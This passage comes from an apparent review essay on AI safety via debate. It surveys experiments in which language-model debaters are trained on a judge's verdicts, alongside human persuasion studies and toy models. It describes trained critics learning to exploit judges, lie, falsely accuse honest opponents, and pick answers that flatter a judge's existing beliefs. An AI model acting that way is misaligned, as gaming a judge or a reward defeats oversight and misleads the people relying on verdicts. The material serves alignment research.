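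However, the comparison is not perfectly even. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore changed less per step than when she trained alone, which could explain some of the delay before she exploits the judge. The researchers also give a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

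They found no clear sign of the cycling between honesty and lying that worried Irving and colleagues. They matched Alice and Bob from different stages of training and found that both had improved early and then levelled off.

#### A weaker judge

The researchers then handicapped the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could no longer work out most problems itself. Each extra turn now helped, whereas early tests with the normal judge had shown no benefit from letting Alice reply to Bob. The handicapped judge stayed reliable longest when Alice could reply, for less time with Bob's critique alone, and for the least time with no opponent. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, the handicapped judge trained Alice almost as well as the normal judge did with a critique alone.

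This seems to conflict with what Elasky and colleagues found, which is that replies add nothing. But they measured verdicts on finished models, and they said replies might still matter in training. A judge that could solve most of the problems without help would also need replies less than one that depended on the debaters.

#### What Bob learned

The reward overrode the debaters' instructions, making Bob less truthful than his prompt asked and Alice more so. In some runs, Bob's prompt told him to be an honest broker and to confirm solutions he found correct. By late in training he rarely conceded, and behaved just like a Bob told to find the strongest case against Alice. In other runs, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way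 to win than defending a mistake.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The result depended on limiting his critiques to 50–150 words. Without a limit, he won nearly every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think debate training will lead to this unless something restrains the players.

The team can tolerate some of it because they discard Bob. In the post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they explain that users get only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that he may lie, provided that Alice's answers become more correct. Winning and being right therefore need to go together only for Alice.

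Another experiment shows that making Bob truthful as well would be much harder. The researchers used the answer key to reward Bob when the judge reached the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, and he made slow progress. Yet when they rewarded him just for marking solutions right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. Apparently he could tell which solutions were correct but struggled to convince this judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its initial judgment too rarely.

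### How much comes from the contest?

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with smaller models and easier mathematics problems. With a weak judge, debate made solutions more accurate than consultancy did, but less accurate than direct training on the answer key did. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, because that judge could grade the solutions almost perfectly from the start.

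In the longer form of the debate, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because the critic had learned to get correct solutions rejected. The solutions kept improving anyway. This is the case of the over-suspicious judge, whose verdicts are mostly wrong but still favour right answers enough for the model to learn from them. The result is encouraging for a developer who will use only the solutions, but a problem for one who wants to use the verdicts as labels.

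Wells and colleagues ran each condition once and call the results "signs-of-life". The Google DeepMind team adds that the starting model had nearly mastered the problem set, which may have led Wells and colleagues to restrict how long it could reason. Still, both experiments indicate that a model can give better answers after training on verdicts, and that a critic rewarded for winning will look for ways to exploit the judge.

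Wells and colleagues also tried letting both debaters propose their own solutions. The two often proposed essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued over trivial details. A training algorithm can learn little from such debates, which is partly why Wells and colleagues had one side propose a solution and the other attack it.

A cheaper way to study the same incentives is to select among many outputs without changing the model. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every combination. If $J(x,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $x$ after critique $c$, then two ideal players would arrive at

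$$\max_x\,\min_c\,J(x,c),$$

the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. Suppose one solution scores 0.9 by itself but 0.4 after the best objection to it, and another scores 0.7 and 0.6. A judge working alone would reward the first, and a judge who had heard both objections would reward the second.

On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and it made almost no difference whether the critique was ordinary or selected to hurt the solution most. Adding a reply from the proposer helped with programming and puzzles, but on formal proofs it raised win rates and lowered accuracy. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

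If an ordinary critique provides nearly all the benefit, there may be little reason to reward the critic for winning, given the habits it picks up. But in the Google DeepMind team's preliminary runs, Alice did no better against a critic that never learned than with no critic at all. One possible explanation is that, over thousands of training debates, Alice could learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and use that on later problems. Selecting the best of ten solutions to a single problem gives her no such opportunity, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. If so, a fixed critic might be enough when Alice is under light pressure to win but fail when the pressure is heavy. Nobody has yet settled the matter by comparing a fixed critic with a trained one over full training runs.

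A reward that matches the theory doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they took care to follow the theory's assumptions.

### What the successes have in common

In the story experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and they could give the judge verified quotations from it. The quotations held both debaters to a source that neither could change. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like this. They point out that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell.

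In the programming and mathematics experiments, nothing was hidden from the judge, but the judge could test individual claims, such as by tracing a program or redoing a line of algebra. This gave true objections an advantage over false ones, regardless of how well the critic put them. The benefit of debate disappeared when judges stopped testing claims, as in the two unsuccessful pairs of Elasky and colleagues.

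Some claims in the hospital debate can be checked. If Bob says that the patient turned down treatment elsewhere because of the promise, he can quote the patient's letter, and the judge can check its date. Alice can cite figures on how many of the five would survive without the drug. A debater who lied about either would risk being caught.

The judges in the story experiments also had little reason to favor either answer at the start, since few people have firm opinions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Michael and colleagues asked them before each debate how likely an answer was to be correct, and in 91% of debates the judge gave a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently when judges already hold strong views, or when the question is ethical or political.

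## How can a debater win without being right?

A debater rewarded according to the judge's verdict can sway the judge with a sound argument, but technical vocabulary or a large number of points might also work. Training will strengthen whichever method is easiest to learn.

One objection to the rule is that it rewards persuasion, because nothing in the rule itself connects the reward to being right. That connection has to come from judges who respond mostly to good reasons and from opponents who defeat attempts to win in other ways. People sometimes overstate the objection by claiming that persuasive debaters will tend to be wrong, but Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive.

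Irving and colleagues discuss the worry under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" and say that their attempts to remove it seemed to make debate worse. One idea was to reward both debaters when both are honest. But nobody can define honesty in advance, and two debaters with a shared reward might settle on consistent lies. Irving and colleagues add that models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without debate, can also learn to fool whatever produces their reward.

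### Sound argument and presentation

A toy model helps to show when persuasion would lead a judge astray. Its numbers are invented. Take a question with a right answer and assign one debater to each side. Suppose the log-odds that the judge picks the right answer are

$$p+e+r.$$

Here $p$ is the judge's prior, written this time in log-odds and not as a probability. The term $e$ is the net weight of sound argument, meaning the good reasons the debaters give for the right answer minus the good reasons they give for the wrong one. The term $r$ is the net effect of presentation, which covers tone, length, speaking order and outright tricks. Kovařík and Carey's formula for weighing pros and cons had no such term. The chance that the right answer wins is

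$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(p+e+r)\right)}.$$

Suppose the judge starts undecided, so $p=0$, and the better arguments favour the right answer by $e=0.8$. Then a debater discovers a trick worth 1.0.

| Who uses the trick | $p+e+r$ | Right answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 0.8 | 69% |
| Only the debater with the wrong answer | −0.2 | 45% |
| Both debaters | 0.8 | 69% |
| Only the debater with the right answer | 1.8 | 86% |

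When both debaters use the trick, its effects cancel and the judge is as reliable as before. This is a point in favour of self-play, where Alice can use anything Bob learns. So we should not expect worse verdicts just because the debaters are very persuasive.

The cancellation fails for tricks that suit one position better than the other. In the hospital debate, Bob can give the promised patient a name, a family and a letter from the other clinic in a hundred words, while Alice has to introduce five patients in the same space. They may be equally good storytellers, but storytelling helps Bob more. Debaters can also invent convenient facts, and a debater with a wrong answer usually has more need to.

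Even when the effects cancel on average, they can make the right answer win less often. Suppose a trick gives an advantage of 2.0 to the right answer on half of all questions and to the wrong answer on the other half. The average of $r$ is zero, but the right answer wins 94% of the time in the first half and 23% in the second. Overall it wins 59% of the time, compared with 69% without the trick. If debaters choose their own answers, they might learn to pick whichever answer the trick helps.

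Tricks do less damage when the arguments are lopsided. With $e=3$, a trick worth 1.0 to the wrong side only lowers the right answer's chances from 95% to 88%. The damage is greater when the good arguments are fairly evenly balanced, or when the judge can't follow them, which makes $e$ small however good they are.

An all-or-nothing reward gives a debater who is losing on the arguments an extra reason to mislead the judge. Suppose the judge sides with whichever answer ends above 50% confidence, and Bob expects his answer to end at 40%. A misleading claim has a one-in-three chance of raising that to 60%, and otherwise lowers it to 10%. Making the claim reduces the judge's average confidence in his answer to about 27%, but raises his chance of winning from zero to one in three. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. If the reward were based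 on the judge's confidence instead, the gamble would lower Bob's expected reward.

### Four detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured something close to $r$ in human judges. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers picked that suspect because many readers of the story had thought them guilty. Both models had the same facts and instructions not to invent any. The judges, who hadn't read the story, read each side's account of the events, then its argument, then its rebuttal.

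The researchers next rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They used four such interventions:

- Anchoring, which rearranges information so that an early impression colours the rest.
- Verbosity, which makes the speeches longer.
- Jargon, which dresses an ordinary point in legal or technical language.
- Fallacies, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones.

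They applied each to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. Including four unaltered debates, there were 68 in total. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit.

Judges chose the first speaker's side 67% of the time when that side had the manipulated speeches, and 50% of the time when the other side had them. Liu and colleagues estimate from these choices that the manipulations moved judges 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people judged each kind. The verbose speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect might belong to $e$.

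The pooled effect is about 0.37 on the log-odds scale. In the toy example, a trick of that size used by the debater on the wrong side would lower the right answer's chances from 69% to 61%. This effect is much smaller than that of the invented trick worth 1.0, but a training algorithm could still reward it.

In the untouched debates, however, 71% of judges chose the first speaker's side, slightly more than when that side had the manipulated speeches. Compared with those debates, the manipulations helped the second speaker a lot and the first speaker not at all. This may well be chance, since only 72 people judged untouched debates, but the 8.6 points come from a statistical model that assumes the manipulations have the same effect for both speakers.

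Even without manipulation, the judges named the culprit in only about half of the debates, which is no better than guessing. In the terms of the toy model, $p+e$ was close to zero, so there was little for the tricks to overcome. In one debate about a stolen necklace, the researchers had lengthened the speeches of the side accusing an innocent colonel. Heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, but one judge chose the colonel because the large pockets of his baggy suit gave him a better opportunity.

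Speaking order might matter even more than the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, the same side opened every debate about a given story, and there were four stories, so the difference could also come from some stories being harder than others. Irving and colleagues expected order might matter, and suggested having the debaters speak at the same time or holding each debate twice with the order reversed.

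Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six language models acting as judges, and kept it only if at least one of them moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate of what jargon or length usually does to a judge. But a verdict-based reward also selects for whatever moves the judge, over far more attempts, so the filter makes the experiment more like training. The experiment can't show whether debaters would find these tricks by themselves, because the researchers told the models which ones to use.

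The more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so nobody told the judge that a third explanation was possible, or that a paragraph of legal vocabulary added nothing. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that presentation can move human verdicts in a debate. But debate's supporters rely on opponents trained to expose such tricks, and the experiment doesn't test how much of the effect would remain against one.

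### Persuasion with nobody answering back

Much larger experiments have measured persuasion when only one side speaks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move each person toward an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and telling it to put the position in terms of the listener's moral values moved them less than that.

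One part of the study closely resembles a verdict-based reward with no opponent. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. The gain in persuasion was smaller for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

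The evidence mostly suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The models seem to have persuaded people by making many claims, and they made more mistakes when they made more claims. For instance, when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

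The follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something neutral, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

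Volume seems to explain most of the AI's advantage here too. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

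These results show that judges who hear only one side and can't check it are very bad at screening out false claims, so a debate has to rely mostly on the opponent to expose them. They also show that selecting for persuasion can reduce accuracy even when falsehoods aren't what makes an argument persuasive.

These studies don't show that a debate between two such systems would produce bad verdicts. Two copies of a model can produce claims at the same speed, and most debate experiments give both sides similar space, so an advantage in volume should largely cancel. We also can't count all of this persuasion as $r$. In the 2025 study, 81% of the claims were accurate, and someone who changes their mind after learning several relevant facts may have good reason to. The political issues had no answer key, so neither study could measure whether people moved toward the truth.

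The one-sided results matter more when the debaters are badly matched. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. On the log-odds scale the gap is between 0.6 and 1.1, about as large as the invented trick in the toy model. A person defending the truth against an unrestricted AI system could lose because of this gap alone. Irving and colleagues similarly say that debaters need to be about equally strong, since otherwise the stronger one may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.

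They are relevant again after training if the developer lets a successful debater talk to users at length, because the user then faces a skilled persuader with no opponent to rebut it. Giving users only the debater's opening answer avoids most of this problem.

The persuasion was also short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reward based on the judge's verdict right after a debate would give debaters full credit for changes of mind that mostly don't last.

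### Can the opponent expose the trick?

In the discussion after *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an audience member asked whether rewarding debaters for winning also encourages them to manipulate people. Julian Michael gave the standard reply, that developers have to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation. He added that the judge could accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, under rules that the opponent helps to enforce.

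Irving and colleagues had proposed a similar rule, under which the judge punishes misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it, even if the verdict then fails to answer the original question. They also considered a debater that could talk a person into something dangerous. They suggested keeping each statement short, so that such an attempt would take several turns and the opponent could warn the judge in time.

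The reply works if exposure is likely enough and costly enough. Suppose a trick is worth $g$ to a debater when it goes unexposed and costs $c$ when it is exposed, and the opponent succeeds in exposing it with probability $x$. On average the trick is worth using only if

$$x < \frac{g}{g+c}.$$

If the penalty for an exposed trick equals the gain from an unexposed one, the opponent must expose the trick at least half the time to deter it. If the penalty is three times the gain, a quarter of the time is enough. So the opponent doesn't have to expose every trick, provided that the judge penalizes the exposed ones heavily enough.

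In self-play, the opponent has a good chance of noticing the trick, because it is the same model and may well have used the trick itself. Irving and colleagues also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute.

Convincing the judge is harder. A false claim can take one sentence to make and five to refute, and a debater who makes 30 claims can leave its opponent with no room to answer them all. The rule that one exposed flaw is enough to win should help, but Irving and colleagues doubt that judges will find it natural. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the powerful one.

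The detective experiment offers some indirect evidence about how judges treat a trick they have noticed. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. Of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the manipulated side. They had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but people may also be quicker to find fault with a side they have already rejected.

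The same 88 people were also no better at finding the culprit. They were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The toy model suggests that noticing a trick, which removes $r$, didn't help because the tricks in this experiment helped the right side as often as the wrong one, and the arguments themselves gave judges little to go on. An opponent who exposes every trick can keep a good argument from being drowned out, but the judge still has to be able to recognise it.

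A rule against manipulation also gives debaters a new way to win, by making false accusations. In debates the researchers had not manipulated, 49% of judges still reported noticing bias, compared with 55% in the manipulated ones. Judges like these might well believe a debater who falsely accuses an honest opponent. The heavy penalty that would deter rare tricks also makes a false accusation more valuable. Something like this happened with the Google DeepMind team's critic when it had no word limit.

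Even a justified penalty can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose Alice defends the right answer but adds an invented statistic that she didn't need. If Bob exposes it and the judge applies the penalty, Bob wins with the wrong answer. That may be worth accepting during training, because Alice learns not to invent statistics, but it is a bad result for anyone who wanted to use the verdict as the answer.

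A developer can catch some of these effects without knowing the correct verdict. If the verdict changes when the same debaters swap speaking order, the judge was responding to something other than the arguments. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If every new statement is still reversing the judge's opinion at the end, the debate isn't working. But a judge who passes both checks could still have been fooled by a trick that works in either speaking order and fixes the judge's opinion early.

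The reply is therefore strongest for false statements that the judge can check, such as an invented passage or a false claim that a program fails on an empty list. It is weaker for jargon and length, which an opponent can point out but a judge may be unable to ignore. It is weakest when everything the debater says is true and the only complaint is about the emotional force of the argument.

Bob's story about the promised patient could be entirely accurate. Alice can object that it distracts the judge from the five other patients, who also have names and families. Bob can reply that the judge ought to see this patient as a particular person to whom the hospital gave its word. To enforce a rule against manipulation, the judge would have to decide whether the story belongs in $e$ or in $r$, which is part of the moral disagreement. In his talk, Michael lists the difference between manipulating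 people and edifying them among the questions researchers still have to answer before AI can help people work out what they really want.

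## Do debaters learn to argue toward what the judge already believes?

The examples in the last section mostly concerned a judge who starts undecided, which is unusual on moral questions. Most people who hear about the promised drug will lean one way before either debater speaks, and a debater rewarded by the verdict can use that lean in two ways.

Debaters can argue toward what the judge already believes in two ways. They can choose the answer the judge already favours, but only if they are free to pick their answer. They can also frame an answer in terms the judge already accepts, which works with assigned sides too. Suppose the judge cares mainly about saving lives. A debater who can choose will say that the hospital may give the drug to the five. Bob, who has to argue that it may not, can say that patients who hear about the broken promise will stay away from the hospital, and that some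 of them will die.

Framing an answer in terms the judge already accepts is probably less worrying than choosing the answer the judge already favours. A good teacher also starts from what the listener accepts, and in self-play both debaters can do it, so much of the effect should cancel. The effect may also be weak, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people less by appealing to their moral values than by giving them facts. Framing can still be unfair, because some answers are easier than others to put in a particular judge's terms. But unlike framing, choosing the judge's favourite changes which answer the debater defends, and the answer is all that users will get if the developer drops the debate after training.

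### What a prior does to the choice of answer

The toy model from the last section, in which the log-odds of a right verdict are $p+e+r$, can show how much this matters. Suppose the judge starts at 75% for the wrong answer, so

$$p=\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx-1.10.$$

If the better arguments favour the right answer by $e=0.8$, as before, and there are no tricks ($r=0$), the total is about −0.30 and the right answer wins 43% of the time.

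With assigned sides, this is a modest success for debate, because the judge would otherwise have given the right answer only a 25% chance. But suppose each debater picks its own answer, and each has an even chance of winning when they pick the same one. A debater's chances of winning are then:

| | Opponent picks the right answer | Opponent picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater picks the right answer** | 50% | 43% |
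| **Debater picks the wrong answer** | 57% | 50% |

Each debater does better by choosing the wrong answer, whatever the opponent does. Both therefore choose it, and the verdict is wrong every time, compared with 57% of the time when sides are assigned. If the arguments were a little stronger, with $e=1.2$, the right answer would win 53% of contests, so both debaters would choose it and the verdict would be right every time. When debaters can choose their answers freely, an answer with even a small advantage therefore wins every verdict.

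Judges also differ in their initial beliefs. Suppose half start out 75% confident in the right answer and half 75% confident in the wrong one. The right answer wins 87% of the time with the first group and 43% with the second, an average of 65%. What happens next depends on what the debaters know.

| | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Assigned sides | 65% |
| Free choice, debaters can't tell which judge they face | 100% |
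| Free choice, debaters can tell | 50% |

Debaters who can't tell what a judge already believes will both pick the right answer, since it wins more often overall, but those who can tell will give each judge the answer that judge prefers. After training, the same model would then tell one doctor that the hospital may break its promise and tell another that it may not.

Hiding the judge's leaning from the debaters therefore helps a good deal when leanings vary, but not when nearly all judges make the same mistake. With these numbers, debaters do better giving the right answer until about five in six judges lean the wrong way. Beyond that, they learn to give the popular answer even if they know nothing about the individual judge. Hiding the leaning also doesn't help when a developer trains against one unchanging judge model, as the Google DeepMind team did, because the debaters meet the same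 leanings in every debate and can learn them from the verdicts.

The result would be less tidy in practice, because the model assumes that debaters know exactly how strong the arguments are and that training finds the equilibrium. Still, the model shows that under free choice, debaters may gain by agreeing with the judge even when they don't have to fool the judge. This drawback counts against the advantage Irving and colleagues claimed for free choice, that nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong.

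Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considers a manager who pays a worker to find something out. She can check the report only against her own imperfect information, so she rewards the worker when the two agree. A worker who has some idea of what she thinks will then shade the report toward it, and the manager learns less than she could have. Stronger incentives encourage the worker to investigate more carefully but also to shade the report more, so the manager may do better with weaker ones.

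In Prendergast's model, nobody is rewarded for exposing workers who shade their reports toward the manager's opinion. Debate adds an opponent. If Alice flatters the judge's opinion, Bob can gain by showing that it is wrong, provided the judge will listen. If the judge won't, Bob does better to flatter the same opinion himself.

### Belief bias

Irving and colleagues raised this danger in 2018 under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", asking whether one debater could persuade a judge of anything if the other opened with a false statement that the judge already believed. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it is valid. For example, people can easily accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would prove that dogs, which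 also need water, are flowers.

They also point out a problem with keeping debates short. Bob's argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Alice has no reason to dispute that premise, so Bob never defends it, and the judge rejects his argument for a reason neither debater knows about.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes something close to this in an informal debate between two experts about theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and so sided with the expert who was lying. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to correct. In the next debate, the organisers let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. This complicates the case for hiding the judge's views, because an honest debater needs to know what the judge thinks in order to correct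 a misunderstanding, even though a dishonest one can use the same knowledge to cater to it.

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies. A developer could take a majority vote among judges, or give more weight to people less prone to belief bias, which earlier psychological research had partly predicted from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions might help too, since people score higher on some science tests when asked what is known rather than what they personally believe. The evidence on time pressure was mixed, and one study found that strong negative emotions reduced the bias. Judges might also improve with training, or developers might learn which questions not to give them.

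The debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's belief bias in whichever direction helps them win. Bob gains by getting the judge to notice it, and Alice gains by strengthening it. Irving and colleagues say their influence would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* generalized this, arguing that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias could give unbiased verdicts, but one who is happy to hear the bias confirmed could become more biased, because the debaters' best strategy is then to confirm it. The paper therefore predicts a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails.

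The toy model has a threshold of this kind when debaters choose their answers. The verdict is always right when $p+e+r$ is above zero and always wrong when it is below. But $p$ and $e$ vary between questions, so no single level of ability makes someone a good enough judge. The same person might be easy to correct about whether doctors may lie to patients, but impossible to correct about whether we owe more to our own children than to strangers. The paper allows for this and says its threshold is only an intuition. The range between clear success and clear failure could also be very wide.

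Majority voting can also help or hurt, because it can cancel out mistakes that differ between judges but makes a shared mistake more likely to decide the verdict. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. In the assigned-sides example with mixed leanings, a randomly chosen judge is right 65% of the time, and a majority of three such judges would be right about 72% of the time. If every judge leans the wrong way and is right only 43% of the time, a majority of three would be right about 39% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 7%.

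### Do models pick the judge's side?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models choose their answers to suit the judge. They first established which side each of four models took on moral and other subjective questions. Then, before each model picked its side for the debate, they gave it a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice.

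When Carro and colleagues gave the models a description of the judge, the models frequently abandoned their earlier position and took the side the judge seemed likely to favour. Without the description, they rarely changed sides. The difference was highly significant both when the models would argue alone and when they would face an opponent ($p<0.0001$). Having an opponent did not reliably make them change sides less often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often when they would argue alone, while GPT-4o and o3 did so more often when they would face an opponent.

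The experiment shows that current models can work out which answer a judge would prefer and will choose it if they are asked to win. It isn't evidence that they flatter people whenever they get the chance, because the prompt told them that their goal was to convince the judge and win. Training on verdicts would strengthen the habit only if it helped them win. This experiment couldn't test that, because the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and did not play the character in the description. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice of side affects a model's chances of winning.

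They also compared how well each model argued for and against its original position. Using Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates skill from wins and losses, they found that all four models were more persuasive when arguing for their original position. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without knowing which was which, it preferred those against the model's original position. It rated them clearer, more relevant and better supported.

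Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view you don't hold takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this explanation from human psychology applies to AI. They also think the persuasion result supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own leaning might explain both results more simply. Haiku may have roughly the same moral views as the four debaters, which is plausible for chatbots trained in similar ways. If so, a model that argues for its own position is usually also arguing for Haiku's, and would win more often even with somewhat worse arguments. In the toy model, Haiku's verdicts reflect $p+e+r$, while the quality ratings were meant to measure something closer to $e$.

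Haiku's verdicts fit this explanation. When different models argued the same question over repeated trials, Haiku chose its more frequent answer 78% of the time in consultancy, 86% in sequential debates and 85% in simultaneous debates. Given the number of trials, coin flips would give about 64%, 61% and 58%. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

However, they didn't measure those beliefs, and for some of their questions, one answer is easier to defend. One question is whether a judge should accept a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A debate judge who answers no every time might be stubborn, or might be responding correctly to much better arguments. Without an answer key, consistent verdicts aren't enough to separate $p$ from $e$.

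### Do arguments correct a mistaken judge?

Research in psychology and computer science also suggests that the judge's prior matters. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2019), which Carro and colleagues cite, Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie studied how people's prior beliefs influence their responses to arguments. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) reported that people's judgments of how good everyday arguments are depend more on their prior beliefs than on the arguments' quality. If that holds for debate judges, $p$ will often outweigh $e$.

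Testing whether debate can overcome a mistaken prior requires questions that have known answers but still divide people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Their judges included people with mainstream or sceptical views and language models given personas with similar beliefs. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did better than consultancy in this study, and the models with personas were more accurate than either the people or the same kind of model without a persona. This is encouraging because many people have firm opinions on these topics.

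*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, from October 2026, is the most detailed test so far. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each participant first picked one of two general statements, for example that people had or had not built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. This let the researchers balance the groups by whether participants' initial general beliefs were true or false.

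Participants then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The other was that it paid for research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again. The debaters had assigned sides, wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds, and didn't know what the participant believed.

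The study analysed 507 human decisions, but the main debate result comes from 92 people. Of these, 41.3% answered the specific question correctly before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards ($p=0.028$). In the consultancy group of 80, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. That group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate group's rose less, from 58 to 68.

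In the debate group, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. Some imbalance is expected when more people start out wrong than right, but if 23 people had changed their minds at random, only about 13 or 14 of them would have moved to the right answer. In consultancy, 16 people moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it. These results are good evidence that people responded to something in the debates that was connected with the truth.

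The size of the gain is less certain. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and its final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, though neither rise is statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, so a gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than sixteen.

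Among the 45 people in the main debate group who began with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half still ended with the wrong answer. This was the largest improvement, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. In the toy model, debaters who could choose freely would learn to give people like these the wrong answer.

Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original question beforehand. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

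### More than one judge

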